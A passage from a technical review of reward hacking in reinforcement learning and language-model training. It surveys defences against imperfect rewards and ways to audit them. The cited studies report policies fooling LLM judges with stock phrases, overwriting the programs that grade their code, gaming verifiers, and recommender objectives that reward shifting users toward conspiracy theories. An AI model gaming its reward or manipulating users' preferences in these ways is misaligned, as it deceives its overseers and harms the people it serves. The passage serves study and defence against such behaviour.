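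The proposed remedy is to re-estimate the value model regularly from new data. This works if the anchor keeps its meaning and the assumed links between the signals still hold. If Twitter moved the "See less often" button to a place where people often pressed it by accident, the refitted model would treat those accidents as proof that a notification had no value, and would precisely estimate something other than value.

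Stored comparisons can become outdated. If raters compared two answers before an election, they may have preferred the one that named the president at the time. A reward model trained on that comparison will keep favouring that answer after it becomes false, and more comparisons from the same period will strengthen the preference.

### When the system changes what people want

Even a reward that matches a person's wishes at every moment can cause trouble if the system influences those wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the usual formalism of reinforcement learning to cover this by adding a "cognitive state". This state includes anything that affects how a person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move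 the person from one state to another. The designer then has to choose which reward function should count.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In that natural state, he rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. Suppose for simplicity that he always rates doing nothing at 0. The best action then depends on whose evaluation counts, on how far ahead the system plans and on which Bob it meets first:

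| Whose evaluation counts | Natural Bob, one step | Natural Bob, three steps | Bob already a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | Do nothing | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
| Bob as he is at each moment | Do nothing | Show conspiracies | Show conspiracies |
| Bob as he is at the end | Show conspiracies | Show conspiracies | Show conspiracies |
| Every version of Bob, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

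The second row changes because the system can accept Bob's initial dislike in exchange for his later approval. If it converts him, he rates the three steps −100, +100 and +100, a total of +100, while doing nothing earns 0. If Bob instead judges the whole sequence after he has changed, he rates all three steps +100, so even a system that plans only one step ahead has a reason to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement come closest to the second row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Ordinary training on human comparisons resembles the third row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. A personal reward model that a designer fits once and then optimises resembles the first. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that all these matches involve simplifications.

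Each rule has drawbacks. Using Bob's initial preferences can lock them in. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist and later changes his mind, the system will try to change it back. This rule can also make someone miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

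The last row is safer but often permits only inaction, because any version of the person can veto a change. The veto also blocks some good influence. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a student who hates mathematical proofs, learns to enjoy them and is then glad to get more. Most people would approve of that change, but it is mathematically identical to Bob's.

Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people, since a system that plans only one step ahead won't give up reward now to get more later. But it can encourage clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either rewarded undesirable influence in some case or was too cautious to be practical.

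These simple examples assume known preferences and use no human data. They prove that common objectives can reward influence, but not that a particular product has learned to exert it. Assuming that the designer knows everyone's preferences strengthens the negative result, though, because even with better measurement, the designer would still have to choose whose preferences count.

### What fresh labels can fix

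When the policy's outputs have changed, an obvious remedy is to label some of the new ones and refit the reward. The error has two parts:

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − the labeller's judgment) + (the labeller's judgment − r*)

Labels on current outputs can reduce the first part of the error but not the second. Raters who overrate worked solutions will pass the same bias on to the refitted reward model. The same applies if GPT-4o-mini supplies new labels for a judge that already shares its tendency to accept half-met criteria. To reduce the second part, the designer needs a labeller who doesn't make the same mistake.

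Egashira and colleagues tested the best case, in which the labeller makes no mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that with a perfect verifier on one training step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the phrase that triggered the error. The task was arithmetic, where perfect verdicts cost almost nothing. If doctors had to supply the verdicts, checking half of all training steps would cancel much of the saving from an automatic reward.

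Retraining can remove known errors but leave others for the policy to find. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, the researchers searched for strings of text that fooled a judge and then retrained it to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives during training fell from an average of 655 to 42 over ten runs, and that retraining prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a new search found strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. A designer would probably have to repeat the search and retraining as the policy changed.

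### A reward model that reads the policy

Because repeated labelling and retraining are expensive, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to keep a reward model up to date without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as well as its text:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and R2M records its last-layer activations.
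2. The reward model combines those activations with its own reading of each answer and gives a score. It relies more on the activations as training proceeds.
3. The policy learns from the scores in the usual way.
4. R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group and treats the first as preferred. It updates the small part of the reward model that reads the activations and produces the score.

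The last step also includes a term that spreads the scores apart, because answers become more alike late in training. The main network inside the reward model stays frozen, and Huang and colleagues report little extra computation.

They compared R2M with other reward models in GRPO training. The figures below are win rates for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and for the smaller Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts:

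| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 32.6% | 75.2% |
| Given further training on real preferences beforehand | 34.3% | 66.3% |
| Scoring layer refitted to its own scores at each step | 33.9% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 39.4% | 81.0% |

The third row shows how little a model can gain from labelling its own data. As with majority voting, training mostly strengthens the preferences the model already had. Huang and colleagues also attribute the small gain in chat to these labels. The labels may not be the only reason for the loss in summaries, because further training on real preferences caused about as large a loss.

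R2M also makes its labels from its own scores, so its advantage must come from something other than the labels. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the policy's activations. When they replaced the activations with random noise in a similar chat experiment, the win rate fell from 38.2% to 26.4%, below the 30.2% for a reward model that was never updated. This is good evidence that the activations contain useful information.

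It is less clear that R2M solves drift. The reward model's accuracy on a standard set of preferences rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in one experiment and 78.6% in another, but this was measured on stored pairs of answers, and drift would show up on the trained policy's own outputs. Unlike Goodfire's probes, which read a frozen copy of the model, R2M reads the policy itself, so the policy might learn to raise its reward by changing its activations. The higher win rates suggest that this was not the main effect in these fairly short runs. The chat answers also became slightly shorter, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

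Neither R2M nor fresh human labels would help with Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may not undo a change the system has caused, because a person who has become a conspiracy theorist may sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. The new labels would be accurate, and the refitted reward would still favor providing those theories.

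## Which reward and training designs limit the damage?

No design removes every error from an estimated reward, so most methods try to limit how much a policy can gain from the errors that remain. Each method assumes something about those errors; corrections for random error, for example, assume that the designer knows how often the verifier is wrong. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found no method that had been shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

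### Why every method needs an assumption

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that a system can't do well if there is no limit on how its reward could be wrong. One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the sensor reads 1.0 in the shower and 0.6 when the robot bakes a cake. Those readings might be correct, but the robot would get the same ones if every true reward were 1 minus the reading, which would make the shower worth 0 and baking worth 0.4.

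A robot that always showers loses nothing if the readings are correct and 0.4 per step if they are reversed. For a robot that always bakes, these losses are swapped. A robot that splits its time equally loses 0.2 per step in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. The general theorem is that if any pattern of errors is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

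Even when few situations have a wrong reward, a robot that simply maximises its reward readings can miss almost all the true reward available, because the situation with the highest reading may be one of the wrong ones. Everitt and colleagues show that this can happen even in an easy task, where many situations have high true rewards and the robot can reach any of them and stay there.

More surprisingly, the same is true of a robot that treats its readings only as evidence about the true reward. It can't find out which readings are wrong, so it settles on whichever reading seems the best sign of a high true reward, even if that reading is wrong. With 100 risky situations, its long-run loss can be as high as 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

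### Information from elsewhere

Part of the difficulty is that the robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, where the sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues consider robots that can also learn about a situation from outside it. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q places distort what the robot perceives, reports about the shower from more than 2q places are enough, because most of them must be correct. One report from a place known to be safe is also enough. The robot can then learn the true reward, and its average loss falls to zero over time.

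Careful human evaluations can meet this condition if the robot receives them in a safe place, such as the laboratory that built it. Watching what people do is less reliable, because their actions mostly reveal the value of situations they could soon reach. For a homework assistant, a rough equivalent is a later test that students take without it, so it can't supply the answers.

The majority argument works for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the robot is. It doesn't help if the person in the kitchen is wrong about showers, since she will give the same wrong answer everywhere.

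### Choosing at random among good options

Even without extra information, a system can avoid simply picking the option with the highest estimated reward. A quantiliser, proposed by Jessica Taylor (2016), chooses at random from the options whose estimated reward is above some threshold. If most of those options are good, it will probably choose a good one.

Everitt and colleagues prove that under the easy conditions above, the average loss is at most

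1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

where n is the number of situations and q is the largest number that could have a wrong reward. If 0.1% of rewards are wrong, the bound is about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the two robots that settle on a single reading.

They tested this on a small grid with 25 squares. One square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. After a million steps, the average true rewards over 100 runs were:

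| Goal squares | Q-learning | Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the bad square. At all three thresholds, the eligible squares are the goals and the bad square, so choosing among them uniformly at random would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantiliser came close to these averages with two or four goals, but did much worse with one goal at the higher thresholds. Its results varied widely between runs because it usually stayed on whichever square it had chosen.

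For a language model, the equivalent is to pick at random from the top-scoring tenth of its answers. This makes any given answer at most ten times as likely as before, so an exploit that appears once in a million answers would appear at most once in 100,000. The protection is much weaker against a common exploit, which may fill most of the top tenth. When the reward is accurate, this method also usually gives a worse answer than picking the top-scoring one. Everitt and colleagues say their general version, for tasks where a system can't just stay in one good situation, needs too much data and computation for practical use.

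### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers also write rewards by hand, usually with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat such a reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, taking into account the situations in which she tested it.

In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass. Her trial maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it.

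The method assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour on her trial maps. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each terrain. The probability that w is the true set of weights is then proportional to

P(w) · e^(β · w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of those weights before the robot sees Alice's reward. φ contains the average features of the behaviour that her reward produces on the trial maps, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were correct. β measures Alice's assumed skill as a designer. Z(w) adjusts for how well the other rewards she might have written would have done.

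No behaviour on the trial maps touches lava, so the lava weight affects neither w·φ nor Z(w). The robot therefore can't learn anything about lava from Alice's reward, even if she explicitly gave lava a weight of zero.

Suppose each step reduces the robot's reward by 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to three possible weights for a step on lava: −20, 0 and +20. A shortcut takes four steps, including one on lava, while a detour takes eight steps on dirt.

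| Lava weight | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 (as written) | −4 | −8 |
| +20 | +16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −24 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written reward takes the shortcut. A robot that accounts for its uncertainty but maximises the average reward also takes it, because the possible weights cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best worst case, which is the detour.

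The same reasoning helps when two signals agree in the trials and later disagree. If two sensors always agreed on the target, a reward based on either would have worked equally well, even though Alice's reward may use only one. The cautious robot therefore looks for a target that both sensors recognise.

In simulations on small maps, a robot using the method reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. The method also helped when the robot received only 50 raw measurements per square and nobody had defined a lava feature. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

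The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that was missing from the trial maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about uncertain cases. The method also has to solve planning problems while inferring the reward, which is slow in complex environments, and it can't find the true reward if no weighted sum of its features comes close. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also represents the written reward as a weighted sum of features specified in advance. Alice's mistakes in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how well the model describes human designers.

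### Limiting how far the policy moves

Most language-model training uses simpler protection, either early stopping or a KL penalty. The two had much the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Both rely on the reward being more accurate near the starting policy than far from it.

It is hard to know when to stop. In the earlier best-of-n example, where the gold reward peaked at d = 2, stopping at d = 1 would keep 75% of the gain, while continuing to d = 4 would lose all of it. If the designer is unsure where the peak is, it is therefore safer to stop too early than too late. Finding the peak requires some trusted measurements, because the estimated reward keeps rising past it.

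#### A penalty based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a penalty from how well the estimated reward tracks the true reward before optimisation. It requires only that the two be positively correlated over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. It defines reward hacking as optimising such an estimated reward and ending up with a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

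One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commuting time falls as average speed rises. But average speed could also rise if some cars held others back on a slip road, which would make the people waiting there take longer to get home.

Let c be the correlation, and measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy. The estimated reward then splits into two parts:

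estimated reward = c · true reward + √(1 − c²) · remainder

Under the reference policy, the remainder has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. A new policy may earn more of the remainder, but how much more depends on how far it has moved. Let w be the new probability of an outcome divided by its old probability. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, and the average remainder can rise by at most √χ². This gives a guaranteed minimum:

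gain in true reward ≥ (gain in estimated reward − √((1 − c²) · χ²)) / c

Suppose training raises the estimated reward by 0.9 standard deviations with a χ² divergence of 1. If the estimated and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.5, the guaranteed gain falls to 0.07, and at 0.3 no improvement is guaranteed. An estimate that correlates more strongly with the true reward therefore needs a weaker penalty on divergence.

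Chi-squared divergence squares the change in probability, so it heavily penalises a policy for making very rare outcomes much more common. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy could produce answers with enormous errors 1% of the time at a KL divergence of only 0.15, but its χ² divergence would be about 100,000.

Limiting χ² divergence from the starting model offers less protection against an exploit that is already common in that model's answers. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's answers, and rewarding it led to collapse. A policy that kept only the answers with that phrase would have a χ² divergence of just about 6.8.

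Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty from comparing the two policies' choices of action, as the usual KL penalty does, to comparing how often the policies encounter each combination of situation and action, known as the occupancy measure. This can detect small changes in action that lead to very different situations. For example, a car that steers one degree further left at every moment soon leaves the road. If a language model's whole answer counts as one action, the two comparisons are the same, and only the choice between KL and chi-squared matters. To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to distinguish the situations that the two policies produce.

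The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic restrictions, blood glucose control and language-model training with a learned reward. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising it without a penalty broke the correlation and left the true reward below its starting level. Penalising changes in occupancy prevented this and improved on the reference policy. In some tasks, it was hard to set the usual penalty on actions high enough to prevent hacking but low enough to allow much improvement. Results also depended less on the strength of the penalty with chi-squared than with KL, which is useful because a designer without the true reward can't easily tune it. To use the guarantee, the designer still needs to estimate c, which requires at least a sample of trusted measurements.

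#### Caution when choosing among answers

The choice of penalty also matters when a designer selects among a model's answers without training it. Under a common form of the chi-squared penalty, the selection method multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to its estimated reward, instead of an exponential of that reward. The factor for an answer with a reward of 0.9 is then only 1.8 times the factor for one with 0.5, compared with 55 times in the earlier KL example.

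This caution discards good answers when the reward is accurate. Hsu and colleagues therefore estimate how many answers to each prompt score near the maximum, and use that estimate to set how cautious their selection rule is. They report that this adaptive rule did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences with several combinations of models. But the estimate uses only the reward model's scores, so it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring answers are good.

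### Asking several reward models

Another approach uses disagreement between reward models as a sign of error. The designer trains several models, for example from different random starting points, and uses

reward = average score − λ · standard deviation of the scores

as a cautious lower estimate. A larger λ penalises disagreement more. An even more cautious rule takes the lowest score.

Suppose three reward models score three replies from the homework assistant. The true rewards are 6 for the guiding question, 4 for the full solution and 1 for a long string of praise.

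| Reply | Three scores | Average | Average minus one standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding question | 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5 |
| Full solution | 6.8, 7.0, 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| String of praise | 2, 4, 18 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 2 |

The praise has the highest average score because one model badly overrates it. Both cautious rules remove that error but then choose the full solution. All three models overrate that solution because they were trained on scores from raters who like worked solutions, and disagreement between models can reveal only the errors they don't share.

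*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested this approach in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a larger model supplying the gold reward. One cautious rule used the lowest score in the ensemble, and another subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average score. With best-of-n selection, these rules almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%, both with clean labels and with 25% label noise. With PPO, they always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. Because the gold model also supplied the training labels, the experiment could not reveal any bias the labels shared with it.

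In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking, because models that were about equally accurate on familiar data gave very different scores to a trained policy's outputs. Groups whose models differed from the start of pretraining worked better than groups whose models differed only in their final training. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with the more varied groups, because every model in them made similar mistakes.

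Newer results on language-model judges support the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent judges. If the errors of every pair of judges were equally correlated, that correlation would be about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. In that study, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. *CARE* (Zhao et al., 2026) had more success by modelling what the judges have in common. Its method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and resisted two stock phrases that fool individual judges. Neither study used the combined judges to train a policy, so it isn't clear whether the benefit would remain once a policy was optimised against them.

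### Occasional access to a trusted measure

A trusted measure can correct errors that all the cheap judges share, but it usually costs too much to use on every answer. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a perfect check every 10 steps was enough that training which would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse took a check every 2 steps. In a run of 500 steps with 256 answers each, those schedules require 12,800 and 64,000 trusted verdicts.

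In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier then passed every answer, so the advantages on its steps were all zero and only the steps with the perfect verifier still trained the policy. This explains why learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau.

Collapse is harder to prevent because the policy learns to produce the trigger instead of doing the arithmetic, and the flawed verifier rewards this between checks. Once all the policy's answers to a question are wrong, even a perfect verifier gives them all zero, which provides no training signal. That may be why infrequent checks only slightly slowed the collapse. A designer who suspects a harmful exploit should probably use trusted checks early, before correct answers become rare.

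Designers can also use trusted checks more efficiently if they know which way the simpler verifier tends to err. Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so *TinyV* (Xu et al., 2026) uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and increased the time per step by 6%. A similar combination in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang et al., 2026) added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

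The second opinion can introduce false positives, and *TinyV* doesn't report how many. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned verifier that wrote out its judgments, and the estimated reward diverged from the true reward near step 450. A verifier that only classified answers resisted exploitation. A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers may not improve training much. *xVerify* (Chen et al., 2025) was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

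### Closing a known loophole

A designer who knows how a policy cheats may be able to change the task so that the cheating no longer works. Some models in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* listed labels instead of finding a rule. The researchers' remedy was an isomorphic verifier, which tests the answer on a version of the problem with the same logical structure but different names. A rule such as "trains with a red carriage go east" still works after the trains are renamed, but a list saying that trains 3 and 5 go east does not. Gupta and Joshi report that this method kept the gap between the estimated and true rewards near zero. The method requires changing the names without changing the right answer, which is easy in formal logic and much harder for medical advice.

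*VeriGate* (Agrawal et al., 2026) instead limits when the policy can benefit from an unreliable reward. Reward models that grade individual reasoning steps provide useful detail, but policies can exploit them. When one supplied the entire reward, a small model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.1 to 31.2. *VeriGate* uses the step-by-step model only when every answer in a group of answers to the same question fails the final-answer check. Such a group would otherwise provide no training signal. This restriction also means that well-presented reasoning can never receive a higher reward than a correct answer in the same group. The method assumes that the final-answer check is sound and does not correct its errors.

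Other fixes protect the grading process. Gupta and Joshi cite these results:

- In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), stronger protection for the graders of tool-using models cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.
- In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.
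- In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, training a judge to reject unfinished answers reduced false positives from stock phrases to 0.1%. The researchers measured this on fixed answers, without training a policy against the improved judge.

The first two take little enough effort to be worth doing routinely. However, most of the evidence for protecting graders comes from evaluations, where the model isn't learning to get around the protection.

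A policy can also learn to cheat from the examples it is trained on before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa et al., 2026), only 1.2% of these examples contained cheating, yet two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Choosing the examples by their true reward removed the cheating learned from them. This selection needs a trusted measure only once, before training begins.

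If the designer can recognise a shortcut but can't block it, training can penalise it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), models could overwrite the program that graded their code. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of answers that showed it. One model's cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its success on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only while the model wrote its answers left the cheating rate at 72.3%.

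After the larger reduction, the model still cheated on a quarter of its attempts. Like R2M, the penalty uses the activations of the policy being trained, so with longer training the policy might learn to cheat without producing the pattern. A low detector score would therefore not be enough to show that cheating had stopped.

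## How can a reward be checked when the truth is not available?

Psychologists have long measured things they can't observe, such as intelligence and personality, so they have had to learn how to check a measurement without a true value to compare it with. Their professional standards ask for five kinds of evidence, and Milli and colleagues apply the same standards to recommender systems. Suppose the homework assistant's reward is the share of practice questions that students answer correctly during a session. The designer could then look for each kind of evidence as follows:

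| Kind of evidence | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover what the designer means by learning? | Ask teachers which parts of the course the questions leave out |
| Cognitive processes | Do students reach right answers by using what they know? | Ask some students to explain their answers, and count those who copied |
| Internal structure | Do the parts of the score fit together as they should? | See whether students who pass one question on a skill tend to pass the others |
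| Relations with other variables | Does the score predict other signs of learning? | Compare it with a later exam taken without the assistant |
| Consequences | What happens when people act on the score? | Train a small system on it and see how teaching and study habits change |

In the field experiment on high-school mathematics, students with ChatGPT solved many more practice problems and then did worse on the test, so the practice score would fail the fourth check. OpenAI's release evaluations for the GPT-4o update failed on content because none of them measured sycophancy. The last check matters more for a reward than for an ordinary exam, because training changes how the system earns its score.

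Evidence about cognitive processes is hard to get from a reward model because it can't be interviewed as a student can. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two methods for finding which internal components determine a reward model's score. The score is a weighted sum of the model's final activations, so the first method splits it into contributions from each component. The second swaps one component's activations between the better and the worse of two answers and measures how far the score moves. If large contributions identified the components that determine the score, both methods would rank the components similarly. With about 695 pairs of answers for each of two open reward models, the average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. A large contribution is therefore poor evidence that a component matters. Swapping tests this more directly, though it can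 create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

### Rewrites that should not change the reward

A designer can test a reward without knowing the correct reward for an answer if they know how it should change when the answer is edited. It should stay the same when the answer is reworded without changing its meaning, and fall when a mistake is added. If the original answer is known to be right, rejecting an equivalent rewrite is an error.

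*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) used this idea to audit four configurations of mathematics verifiers. The audit started with 4,990 reference answers and applied 43 kinds of change, some of which preserved the meaning and some of which didn't. It produced 307,420 verdicts without human graders.

| Verifier | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison after tidying the answer | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
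| Text, then numerical, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% | Unsimplified expressions that it couldn't process (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

Math-Verify often accepted an expression but rejected the same expression when it ended with a full stop. Difficult mathematical notation caused few of its failures. The second verifier in the table never rejected an equivalent answer that it could process, so its failures need a different fix. It also accepted answers that were wrong by 1 whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. The other three verifiers rejected all such answers.

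These percentages are more useful for finding faults than for predicting error rates in training. Xin tested each verifier only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the inputs differed between verifiers. Changes to spaces and punctuation made up about half of the rewrites for the default Math-Verify setting and about two thirds for the plain one, but a real policy may rarely end an answer with a full stop, or may learn not to. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin created to cover rarer formats, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two verifiers changed places. The two Math-Verify settings still disagreed on 49.9% of pairs in the main audit, which is a good reason to report the exact configuration.

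Reward models have similar problems. *reWordBench* (2025) found that changing only the format of mathematical answers could reduce a reward model's ranking accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, even to kinds of changes they hadn't seen in training.

A reward model can pass a rewrite test before training and still reward style afterwards. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length usually moved the score by less than 0.1. Pairing solutions with unrelated questions typically lowered one model's scores by about 0.8 but hardly changed the other's.

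They then trained a small Qwen model using only a step-grading model's score as the reward. On new contest problems, the average score was 0.246 for the original policy and 0.641 for the trained one. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions, with their mathematical content unchanged, lowered the average to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

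Most of the other 57% of the gain probably came from errors that rephrasing doesn't remove, rather than real improvement, since accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%. The 43% is also uncertain. The comparison didn't include rephrased solutions from the original policy, so some of the drop could come from rephrasing itself. The reward model that passed the earlier test was a larger version of the one used in this training run, so the two results don't show that one model's behaviour changed. They are still a reason to repeat rewrite tests on the trained policy's outputs.

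### Comparing the reward with a more trusted one

Rewrite tests can't show whether a new answer is right. Suppose a verifier's pass rate rises from 50% to 80% during training. The additional passes might all be right answers or all be wrong ones, and the record of passes and failures would look the same. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a designer's observations during this kind of training are generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts. Those observations also can't guarantee a way to reduce these wrong answers without losing right ones.

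They therefore add audits, which check whether some of the answers are correct, and use the results to correct training. At the current policy, a correction strong enough to outweigh the verifier's opposing pressure makes right answers more likely and makes wrong answers that the verifier accepts less likely. In experiments that included a language model, auditing only some answers reduced these accepted errors and increased correctness.

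A designer can also keep a gold reward out of training and watch for its score to diverge from the training reward, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But if the policy's outputs fool the gold judge too, both scores can rise together, and a designer who saw only those scores would think training had worked. Gupta and Joshi describe an example from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu et al., 2026). When the training judges graded without reasoning first, policies exploited judges of every size. When the training judges reasoned first, the policies learned to write answers that also fooled the gold judge, and one reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

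More gold judges would help only a little if they shared errors, as the nine judges described earlier did. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked those models, which came from seven families, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth this many independent ones:

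k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

The measured correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 independent judges. An unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.6. The figures of 0.44 and 2.3 given earlier assumed exactly two effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

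Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so an "error" can be a defensible reading that most annotators didn't share. This may make the accuracy figures look worse than they would on clearer questions. The number of effective votes was also about two on RewardBench, a set of paired answers, so the correlation doesn't seem specific to this task.

Correlated mistakes affect comparisons with a gold judge in the same way. Suppose the training judge and the gold judge each wrongly pass 20% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, the gold judge also passes a fifth of the bad answers that the training judge passed. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.39, it passes about half of them. A different kind of gold measure, such as an expert's verdict, a formal proof or a later exam, is therefore more useful than another language model of similar accuracy.

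An auditor can also read the outputs and look for signs of cheating. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the study that gave judges eight artificial biases, an AI agent without access to the judge flagged all six training runs that had reward hacking. They also cite *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande et al., 2026), in which a language model looked for artificial examples of cheating in programming tasks. Comparing ten attempts at a time raised its score from 0.45 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. For cheating that required understanding what the program was meant to do, scores stayed between 0 and 0.4. If such a detector finds no cheating, that is therefore weak evidence that a policy isn't cheating.

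### How much does accuracy on a test set reveal?

Designers usually evaluate a reward model on stored pairs of answers by counting how often it gives the better answer the higher score. Lambert and Calandra (2023) questioned this practice in *The Alignment Ceiling*. They reported that reward models typically agreed with held-out human preferences 60% to 75% of the time, and argued that nobody had shown that a higher reward-model score would lead to better results in later evaluations.

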